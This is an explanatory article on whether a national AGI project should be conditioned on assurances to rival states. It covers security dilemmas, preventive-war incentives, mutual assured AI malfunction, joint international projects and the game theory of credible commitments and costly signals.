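# Assurances to rival states as conditions of a national AGI program

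## What a national AGI project is and why rivals might fear one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. A national AGI project is a program in which a government directs or controls the development of AGI, whether it owns the laboratories or contracts with them. Other governments might fear that the state running the project would use AGI against them, which would give them reasons to race to build their own AGI, sabotage the project or attack it. Some writers on AI safety and international security therefore want any state that starts such a project to give its rivals assurances. An assurance is a commitment not to harm a rival, or to give it something, if it refrains from attacking or racing. Most of the literature concerns a hypothetical American project with China as the rival.

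Writers use different terms. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) prefer "powerful AI" and treat AGI as a similar term. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) write about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, because they think the case for a military advantage is clearest at that level.

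### How far the United States has gone

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended, first among its proposals, that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The Commission's 12 members approved the report unanimously, but its recommendations are not binding because the Commission, which Congress created in 2000, is only an advisory body. The report defines AGI as systems that equal or better people in every cognitive domain and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The program would work through private firms, with Congress authorizing and funding multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. The secretary of defense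 would also give AI equipment a "DX rating," a procurement label that moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

A government could go further than contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a scenario in which Washington brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. It might do so under the Defense Production Act, which allows the executive to compel companies to accept defense contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. A president who took control of the supply of computing power might in effect end large training runs outside the project without nationalizing any company. Lawyers dispute whether that would work, especially without the support of Congress or the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is likely or wise.

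The steps Washington had taken by December 2026 fall well short of this. President Donald Trump made the same comparison in November 2025, in an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." But the order puts the Department of Energy in charge of a computing platform where researchers can train scientific models on federal data and automate experiments, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. It does not mention AGI or give the department authority over AI companies. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, gives the goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. The first year's portfolio came to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission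 Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to rebrand AI as "Super Intelligence," according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The administration's "Super Intelligence Force," which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, is therefore a task force on AI in general, not a program to build a superintelligence.

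Trump also signed an accord that month with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the companies each agreed to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only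 if the developer chooses to take part, Newsday reported.

The state is more deeply involved on the military side. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national security memorandum that Trump signed the following month. The memorandum calls for new high-security computing facilities to run future AI systems. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system the armed forces depend on. These measures make the government a large and demanding customer, but they do not put it in charge of what the companies build next or set AGI as a national goal. On this evidence a national AGI project is still hypothetical, though a foreign intelligence service might find the same measures more alarming.

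### Decisive advantage and the motive to attack early

AGI might be worth fighting over because it could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on all others and keep that position. Patell and Guest mention several ways AI might contribute to one, including new kinds of weapons, devastating cyberattacks and very subtle influence operations. The threat of nuclear retaliation makes such an advantage hard to gain. A weaker nuclear power is safe today because it could do unacceptable damage to an attacker. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might well win an all-out war with China but would not risk the destruction of a major American city to do so. They therefore name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement,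 and it would have to undermine the other side's ability to retaliate.

Nobody knows whether AI could meet these conditions, and Patell and Guest stress how demanding the second one is. Their argument does not depend on AI meeting them, because a government can act on a threat it merely believes in. The worst case it would have in mind is what they call "trampling," in which a country uses a decisive advantage to end another country's existence as a sovereign state.

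A state that builds AGI only to defend itself can still alarm its rivals. In what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so the second responds in kind and both end up worse off. Advocates of an American project usually make a defensive argument, that the United States must have AGI first so that no adversary can use it against Americans. But a data center built for that purpose looks the same to Beijing as one built for conquest. American statements do little to suggest a defensive purpose. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the administration's judgment that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence," and the White House wants "overmatch against every adversary." Katzke and Futerman also quote Anthropic's chief executive,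 Dario Amodei, who wrote of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies and an "eternal 1991," a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Katzke and Futerman describe the resulting contest as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that nobody raced and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If Katzke and Futerman are right, assurances that change these expectations could also change behavior.

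A rival that cannot keep up could instead launch a preventive attack, using force or sabotage now to stop another state from becoming stronger later. It might target data centers or chip factories with cyber operations or conventional weapons, hoping the fighting would stay limited. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a state can race without much risk of such an attack only if its adversaries do not see what is at stake, do not know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves.

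Suppose that state A is building AGI and state B is considering a strike. B counts being at A's mercy as a loss of 100 and the strike, with all its consequences, as a loss of 20. If *p* is the probability that A will end up dominating B, then B's expected loss from waiting is 100 × *p*, and B does better to wait as long as *p* is no more than one in five. (In the general form that Patell and Guest give, B holds back only if *p* is at most the loss from conflict divided by the loss from domination.) The value of *p* depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether A is on course to get one, and whether A would want to use it to destroy B. If B gives each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, then *p* is one in eight and B waits. If progress in AI then convinces B that the first two are true, *p* rises to one in two and B strikes, although A's intentions have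 not changed. To keep B waiting, A would have to lower B's estimate of the third from one in two to one in five.

The example shows why reassurance can be useful without being perfect, and why a rival may want more of it as the technology improves. The numbers are invented, though, and real governments do not decide on war by multiplying three estimates. Writers on the subject also disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is.

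### Companies as arms of the state

This problem may begin before a government takes over the work. American AI companies are private and have customers and shareholders to please, but the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo suggests that a rival may not give much weight to the distinction between private and government work.

AlphaGo, a program built by the company Google DeepMind, could only play the board game Go. In 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, found that the match still drew intense interest at the highest levels of the People's Liberation Army. The army held seminars and symposiums on it, and its strategists saw the match as a turning point and as proof that AI could do the kind of analysis and planning that command in war requires.

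In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation, Xiao found that AlphaGo's release set off a significant increase in the Chinese army's publications on military AI. Xiao studied more than 11,000 Chinese military publications, using a statistical method to estimate what would have happened without the release. Xiao calls this a "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Patell and Guest quote a passage saying the publications show that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities."

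This is good evidence that a rival's military will take a company's achievement as a measure of its home country's power. It is weaker evidence that Chinese officers held the more alarming belief that Google took orders from Washington. A surge of publications also falls far short of a decision to attack. The American report *Red Lines* (2026) views Chinese companies in a similar way. It counts at least seven Chinese developers of formidable AI systems and treats their products as tools of a Communist Party that "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector."

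The inference has some basis. Patell and Guest observe that the American government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that stay independent, and may later become more entangled with them. Their evidence at the time was a set of awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The May 2026 agreements on classified networks have since strengthened the point.

Formal state control would make rivals more suspicious. When companies build AI to sell it, a rival can find an innocent explanation for most of what they do. Such explanations are harder to find for a secretive, government-directed project with military contracts. But a government that runs the project can at least give orders that match its promises, while one that does not control its laboratories can promise little about what they will do.

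### What an assurance is, and the five commitments

Deterrence threatens a rival with harm if it attacks, while assurance reduces the danger it faces if it waits. In the example above, deterrence would make striking worse for B. Some strategists would rely on a form of deterrence for AI called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state expects sabotage if it seeks dominance. Deterrence and assurance can work together, since a threat does little to restrain a government that expects to suffer just as much if it complies.

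A treaty sets out obligations that two or more states accept together. It may contain assurances, but a state can also give an assurance alone, in a speech or a law. Treaties and assurances may also differ in purpose. Katzke and Futerman want an agreement under which no state builds superintelligence, while the assurances discussed here let the project continue and limit what its owner may do with the result. Hastings-Woodhouse asks for such a limit by recommending that the project's leaders plan from the start for an outcome in which adversaries keep their sovereignty.

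Critics may call all this a concession, but Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, which would suffer greatly in a war with a near-equal even if it won. They recall that American planners at times during the Cold War shaped their nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win. The reply is convincing for a promise not to destroy another country, because a state that makes it gives up nothing it ought to want. It is less complete for promises of technology or money, because these give the rival something of value, and the United States must judge whether the peace is worth what it gives away.

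Proposals for a national AGI project draw on five commitments:

- **Declared purposes:** the government states in advance what it will use AGI for and what it will not do with it.
- **Limits on military use:** it rules out certain weapons or operations, or puts legal and institutional obstacles in their way.
- **Shared safety techniques:** it gives rivals methods for keeping AI under human control, so that an accident in their laboratories becomes less likely.
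- **Shared benefits:** it promises other countries, rivals among them, a part of the wealth, medicine and technology that AGI may produce.
- **Verification:** it offers rivals some means of checking that it is keeping the other four.

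## The argument for making assurances a condition

The argument for making these commitments a condition of a national AGI project has five premises:

1. Rivals may see the project as a threat to their survival.
2. Their fear could lead them to race recklessly, sabotage the project or attack it.
3. Assurances can lower the fear.
4. Assurances cost less than they save.
5. The best time to settle them is when the project begins.

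Some advocates of mutual threats accept the first two and reject the third. Writers who favor assurances disagree about which ones to give.

### Who proposes which commitment

Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to building assurances into the project itself. Officials would set up a separate verification project, perhaps in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, to develop ways of checking that states are keeping an agreement to limit AI. They would also write detailed plans for crises. Under one plan, if a catastrophic risk forced the American project to pause, Washington would tell Beijing, ideally with evidence that Beijing could check, and propose a nonproliferation treaty. Another would deal with a nuclear-armed adversary that threatened to attack because it thought the project was close to a decisive advantage. The project would also have to reach an outcome that leaves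 adversaries their sovereignty, and do so without violence or provoking retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and thinks the project should turn to diplomacy if this proves impossible. These are mostly instructions to American officials, though, and they can't reassure Beijing unless Beijing knows about them.

Patell and Guest focus on what the United States would promise and how it could bind itself. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten the existence of other countries, even if AI made that easy. The government might publicly promise to respect its adversaries' sovereignty. Developers could write the same principle into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave, and institutional rules could make the principle harder to remove.

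In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, describes a wider set of inducements under the name "reassure and reward." These could include joint AI development and technology exchange between American and Chinese firms, or arrangements that let outsiders see enough of the American program to calm their suspicions. The United States might even deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, so that rivals would know they could still stop the program. Mueller offers these only as possibilities to consider.

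Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the fullest list of assurances, though for an international project rather than a national one. Its draft treaty would have a group of mostly democratic countries build AGI together for the benefit of all humanity. The members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries that stayed outside but met certain conditions would receive a fraction of the profits, access to some of the models and a fair share of any resources that AGI made newly valuable.

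None of these four proposals contains all five commitments. Forethought's does not offer to share safety techniques, and its verification would mostly apply to outside countries, which would have to show that they had not trained large models without permission. The five-part package therefore combines several people's ideas, and no government has adopted it.

### Whether AGI would threaten a nuclear power's survival

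A nuclear-armed rival has good reasons to doubt that AGI could destroy it. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the same collection, argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, and its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7 percent of the United States'. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another one protected it. Today its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made the United States much richer and its conventional forces much stronger, the United States still could not conquer China safely.

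Fearon writes that to escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, and the defender could add decoys to make it harder. Even a superintelligent planner would have no real data for estimating the chance of success. An AI-enabled cyberattack might disable the enemy's command systems instead, but the effect would probably be temporary, and a worried government could cut those systems off from outside networks more thoroughly.

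Fearon thinks the prospects for a perfect defense are even worse. An opponent can use missiles that change course unpredictably, launch more missiles than the defender can track, or deliver a weapon without using missiles. His one real exception is an AI that could control people's minds on a large scale, which he regards as fanciful.

This is a strong argument against the fear that one state could use AGI to conquer another that has well-protected nuclear forces. Most countries have no such forces, so it does not apply to them. Fearon also accepts that AGI might make a first strike against a rival's current forces more likely to succeed. The rival would probably respond with new weapons and new ways of deploying them, which would create new dangers. Russia's worries about American missile defenses, for example, appear to be one reason for its development of a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed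 torpedo. A government might therefore be alarmed by an AGI project and respond dangerously, even if the project never threatened its survival.

If Fearon is right, a rival's own submarines may reassure it better than any American promise could. An assurance would then only need to keep the rival from panicking while it makes its forces secure.

### Whether fear would lead to an attack

Mueller responds to arguments like Fearon's by saying that beliefs matter more than facts. Leaders decide whether to attack based on what they expect AGI to do, and they have to decide before anyone can find out whether they are right.

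There is some evidence that beliefs about AGI affect people's judgment in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game's designers, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, suggested that a lagging state would feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected other states' autonomy after the arrival of transformative AI. That is close to an argument for assurances. But players do not face the consequences of a war they recommend, and real leaders may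 be more cautious.

Several researchers think a preventive war is unlikely. Among the writers Patell and Guest cite, Burdette and colleagues rate the danger lowest and Hendrycks and colleagues rate it highest. Mueller himself co-wrote a 2025 article with Burdette and two others in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't." One can consistently hold that a war over AGI would start from what leaders believed and expect that, in most cases, they would not believe anything alarming enough to start one.

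*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI program. Policymakers with no experience of a decisive AI advantage are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the program, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would. It is also hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the paper also points out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to prevent a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI were plainly in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

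The first of these reasons may not last. The Chinese army's interest in AlphaGo in 2016 suggests that at least some officers do not treat advanced AI as science fiction, and disbelief becomes harder to sustain as the technology improves.

Mueller adds two reasons why China in particular might not attack. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. An attack would destroy the research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. A national project would remove much of that doubt, because its purpose would be to put the government in charge. It might also weaken the first reason. Katzke and Futerman observe that rivals can keep up with an American project if their spies can get into it, but may turn to force if they cannot. A national project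 with excellent security would therefore give China more reason to attack.

War is the worst outcome but probably not the most likely one. Patell and Guest mention that governments afraid of falling behind might develop and deploy AI more recklessly, which requires no decision to attack anyone. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several scientists on the original Manhattan Project later blamed its lack of caution on mistaken estimates of how close Germany and the Soviet Union were to a bomb. Covert sabotage falls somewhere between recklessness and war, as a government can try it without expecting war to follow. The premise is most convincing for recklessness and sabotage, and much less convincing for a large military strike.

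### Whether assurances can lower the fear

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack on an AI project into three strategies, each of which affects a different part of the attacker's calculation. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack less likely to succeed. A state can hide, harden or spread out its facilities, build spare ones, or strike the rival's weapons first. "Threaten and respond" makes an attack worse for the attacker by promising retaliation. "Reassure and reward" makes not attacking more attractive.

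Neither defenses nor threats of retaliation can fully protect an AGI project. A state has to pay for most of its defenses in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. A threat to retaliate for a missile strike on a data center is believable, but a small act of sabotage may not seem to justify retaliation, and the victim may never learn who was responsible. Assurances could reduce the remaining risk, because even a government that expects to escape blame would have less reason to sabotage a project it did not fear.

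Mueller is cautious about how much reassurance can achieve. A country's reputation changes slowly, and foreign observers can nearly always find some action or remark that fits what they already suspect. If words and actions conflict, they will believe the actions. Racing hard for AGI will make it harder for a country to appear harmless, though holding back may not earn it much trust. Rewards raise similar doubts, because the giver can withdraw them. They tend to work best when they continue over time and depend on good behavior. Mueller suspects that, for now, the strategy is more promising for America's relations with other countries than with China.

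Patell and Guest think their proposed measures would probably not fully reassure China if it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it to destroy the Chinese state. A real government would be less sure of both, and partial reassurance could then be enough, as in the example of states A and B. The promise also might not have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs to trust it only for those ten years.

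Katzke and Futerman are more skeptical of promises. A public commitment works because breaking it would damage a government's reputation, and they argue that no realistic commitment between states could carry a penalty to match the stakes when a country's survival is in question. They would rely instead on verification, which would let each side check whether the other was complying. Their objection is a serious one for promises about what a state will do with AGI once it has it, because an inspector may be able to establish whether a large training run is taking place but not what a future president will decide. Assurances about use are therefore most plausible when the rival is uncertain and not yet desperate, and when they come with something the rival can observe.

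### Whether assurances cost less than they save

The most common objection to assurances is that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that restraint serves American interests by making a terrible war less likely. Their answer shifts the dispute to how much the United States should concede to reduce that risk.

Assurances are worth giving if their drawbacks are smaller than the reduction in the probability of war multiplied by the harm the war would do. Suppose that a preventive war would do the United States 1,000 units of harm, and that the chance of one is 2 percent. Assurances that cut the chance to 1 percent would prevent an expected 10 units of harm, so they would be worth giving if their drawbacks amounted to less than that. Even assurances that eliminated the risk would prevent only 20.

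Even for someone who accepts the rest of the argument, the low estimates of the risk of preventive war therefore limit how much is worth conceding, especially in large transfers of money or technology. Assurances may still have a point, and this calculation leaves out the other dangers. If assurances also made China less likely to cut corners on safety, that could be worth more to Americans than the small reduction in the risk of war, because an AI that escaped human control in China would threaten them too.

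Some assurances also interfere with other kinds of protection. As Mueller points out, a state cannot make its data centers as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals. If it shares technology and is open about its research, other states may become less hostile but better able to attack. Mueller looks for measures that avoid such conflicts. Spare capacity makes an AI program harder to cripple without threatening anyone, and better methods of tracing cyberattacks help deter them without making a rival less secure. He also recommends talks with China on reducing the risks of AI.

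### Whether to settle them at the start

Hastings-Woodhouse says the project's leaders should plan for what comes after AGI as soon as the work begins, "if not long before." One reason is that some of the tools take time to build. Brundage, a contributor to the same collection as Mueller and Fearon, notes that governments needed years to negotiate earlier arms control agreements and do the research that made them verifiable. Hardware that could enforce limits on AI chips might also take several years to develop.

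A state also has more incentive to bind itself while it still needs something from others. Before it has AGI, the United States would benefit from China's restraint and could offer its own in return. Afterward it might have little to gain from such a bargain, and China would know this. Early assurances leave time to correct mistakes. Patell and Guest warn that a government might not discover until too late that its promises had failed to convince anyone. They say regular diplomacy would help it find out sooner.

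There are also reasons to wait. Officials who draft a promise at the start do not know what AGI will be able to do, so they may rule out something harmless and overlook something dangerous. An early assurance could also cause some of the alarm it is meant to prevent. If Washington promised never to use AGI to destroy another country, Beijing might conclude that American experts thought AGI could do so. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is already anxious, and a badly worded assurance could have that effect.

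Forethought deals with part of this problem by making its treaty temporary. The members would replace it with a permanent arrangement within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. A national project could similarly commit at the outset to a few general limits and a date for reviewing them. But a rival might worry that the review would come just when the United States had become strong enough to drop the limits. The promise not to destroy other states should probably be settled at the start, along with the work on verification, while detailed rules about weapons or the division of wealth can follow.

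### Threats and resilience as alternatives

The best-known alternative, mutual assured AI malfunction, relies on threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. If one state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals disable the project. They might begin by covertly spoiling training runs and, if necessary, go on to physical attacks on data centers. Because every state expects this, none should try. Patell and Guest quote a later paper in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja assert that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building such trust.

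Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious moment to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other and might strike by mistake. The objection about targets applies more to bombing than to the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and his coauthors would start with, but the uncertainty about when to act affects both.

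If mutual assured AI malfunction worked, states would not need promises about how a rival would use superintelligence, because no state would get it alone. They would still need the assurance that must accompany any threat, which is that rivals will spare a state that complies. For that, both sides have to know where the limit is and be able to tell whether anyone has crossed it.

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with an assurance in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs. They would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind, and make their societies more resistant to harm from AI. This resilience is the centerpiece of the proposal, and ranges from hardened data centers and cybersecurity to disaster recovery. Mazarr acknowledges that the two countries trust each other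 too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and treats the pledge as a base to build on.

An American promise not to attack Chinese data centers would let China continue its AI work, but it would not stop the United States from using AGI against China. Mazarr partly addresses this gap by asking the United States to show restraint in using its new capabilities, so that others do not expect it to subjugate them. The plan also rests on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither side could gain complete dominance at a single moment. If the forecast were wrong and one side suddenly pulled ahead, the other would be strongly tempted to break its pledge.

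Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put even more weight on resilience. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry hard to disrupt and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries built, so that it could avoid disaster however the race to AGI turned out. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It would reduce America's need for assurances from China, because the United States would have less to fear from China's success, but it would do less to ease China's fear of the United States. If China adopted the same strategy, each country would rely on its own defenses and assurances would become less important. The two governments might still want promises about some weapons, because some that can counter an attack can also be used to make one.

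### Forgoing superintelligence or building AGI jointly

Katzke and Futerman would rather no state built superintelligence. They call the American race for it a trap because the assumptions that seem to justify the race also make it dangerous. A project that promised a decisive advantage would invite a preventive attack. It would also probably depend on AI improving extremely fast, which is when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. And if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as well as their country's enemies, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

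Payoffs of the kind Katzke and Futerman use show how much trust it would take to escape what they call a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. If *q* is the probability that the other state will hold back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is the better choice whenever *q* is greater than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

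The result depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and the two states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) reports on a study that found the contest between the United States and China could take this form. In that case trust would not be enough, and an agreement would need penalties or rewards large enough to change the payoffs. The disagreement over the payoff is about whether a lone winner could enjoy its victory, given the chance of war, loss of control and tyranny along the way.

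Supporters of an agreement also differ over enforcement. Katzke and Futerman expect the danger of conflict to be enough to enforce one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that, if diplomacy has failed, expressly allows military action, including narrowly targeted airstrikes, against a state that tries to build superintelligence. The paper adds that any use of force should stop once the threat is gone. That limit is itself an assurance, since a government will be more willing to accept such a treaty if it knows that others cannot use it as an excuse for a wider war.

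An agreement to forgo superintelligence would make promises about its use unnecessary, but each side would need convincing evidence that the other was not building it in secret. The agreement would also leave out less capable AI, and Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian systems are too hard to tell apart. A government could therefore keep the agreement and still run a national project to build AGI that fell short of superintelligence, and its rivals might want assurances about that project.

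The joint project that Forethought describes would replace some promises with shared control. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and several countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centers down. If technically possible, the members would also encrypt the finished models and divide them among themselves, so that no country could use them alone. Canada would then not have to trust an American promise, because it could help stop the United States from breaking it.

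China's position would be different. Forethought would encourage it to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse to allow that. The United States would also hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions by itself. China might see this as an American project with allies attached, better funded than a purely national one and further ahead of its competitors. Forethought proposes offering countries outside the project a pledge to respect their sovereignty and a share of the proceeds. The plan therefore replaces assurances among its founders but still needs them for China, the country most likely to fear the project and most able to act on that fear.

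## What makes an assurance credible

A promise helps only if the rival has good reason to expect the state to keep it. Scholars call such a promise a credible commitment. A state can supply that reason by giving its rival evidence that it does not want to dominate anyone. It can also bind itself so that domination would be a bad choice, or impossible, even for leaders who wanted it.

Information reassures a rival only if the truth is reassuring. Before the Second World War, as Powell recounts in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), British officials were at first unsure how far Hitler meant to go. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede, so better information made war more likely. Even a state with harmless intentions may convince its rival that it means well today but be unable to show what its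 next leaders will want.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, so a dishonest state can make it as easily as an honest one. For example, a diplomat might privately tell a foreign counterpart that his government has no hostile plans. Patell and Guest think a rival may still learn something from such talk if American officials emphasize the same goals year after year. But this is weak evidence, and a government that fears for its survival will want more.

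A costly signal conveys intentions or changes incentives because it carries a cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to incur a cost later if they break their word, typically by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. They sink costs when they incur them immediately, for example by mobilizing troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes these kinds by when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later. The possible combinations of these two properties give four kinds of signal.

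| Signal | When the state pays | Everyday example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A smoker bets a friend $500 that she will quit | A president publicly promises to defend an ally |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A company spends heavily to advertise a new product | A country builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory |
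| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | An employee signs a two-year lease to show that he will stay in town | The country pays to staff and guard the base every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it does as it said | Someone who threatens to move out has already packed | A government that threatens war builds bomb shelters, which would reduce its losses |

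The base, the shelters and the packed bags are Quek's examples. Most real actions combine more than one kind of signal. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing troops both sinks costs, because the state pays whatever happens, and ties hands, because it makes the state more likely to win a war.

A signal does not always have to be costly to be credible. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo, which would have made a war less costly for the United States. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. According to Quek, this report was among the last that Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Quek tested all four signals in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each signal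 improved credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. This result is encouraging for anyone designing an assurance that a legislature might accept, though the participants were ordinary Americans who faced no consequences for being wrong.

Fearon and Quek mainly study threats, where a state wants to show that it is willing to fight. An assurance has the opposite purpose, and some signals that work for threats do not work for assurances.

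### A game of restraint

Patell and Guest show this with a simple game between two states. State A is building AGI, and state B must decide whether to attack before A succeeds. A is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which it is, but B knows only the odds. The game then has three steps:

1. A chooses a signal of size *m*.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the game ends and each side loses *c*, the cost of the conflict.
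3. If B has waited, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate B.

If A dominates B, B loses *V_B*, which is greater than *c*. An aggressive A gains *V_D* from domination, while a restrained A gains nothing. If A leaves B alone, both payoffs are zero.

Suppose that A ties its hands, so that it incurs a penalty *m* only if it dominates B. An aggressive A then gets *V_D* − *m* from domination and zero from restraint, so it will hold back only if *m* is at least as large as *V_D*. If *V_D* is 50, a penalty of 60 would leave an aggressive A worse off by 10 if it dominated B, so B can safely wait. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive A would still gain 20 from domination.

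Tying hands can restrain an aggressive state, but B cannot tell whether A is aggressive from the fact that A accepted the penalty. Suppose that only a restrained A made the promise and that B attacked any state that refused. An aggressive A that refused would lose *c* in the attack. If it made the promise instead, it would avoid the attack and could later choose between *V_D* − *m* and zero, so it would never end up with less than zero. An aggressive A would therefore always make the promise too.

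The exception is an aggressive A that thinks it dangerous to leave its advantage unused, perhaps because B would catch up. If it counts that danger as a loss of at least *c*, and the penalty is at least *V_D* + *c*, it would rather fight at once than make the promise, and its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive.

Sunk costs fail as assurances because A pays them whether or not it dominates B, so an aggressive A still gains *V_D* by dominating B. Paying them also doesn't show that A is restrained. Suppose *c* is 10 and *V_D* is 50. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid an attack, while an aggressive A would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the same attack and keep its chance of gaining 50. Any price high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one.

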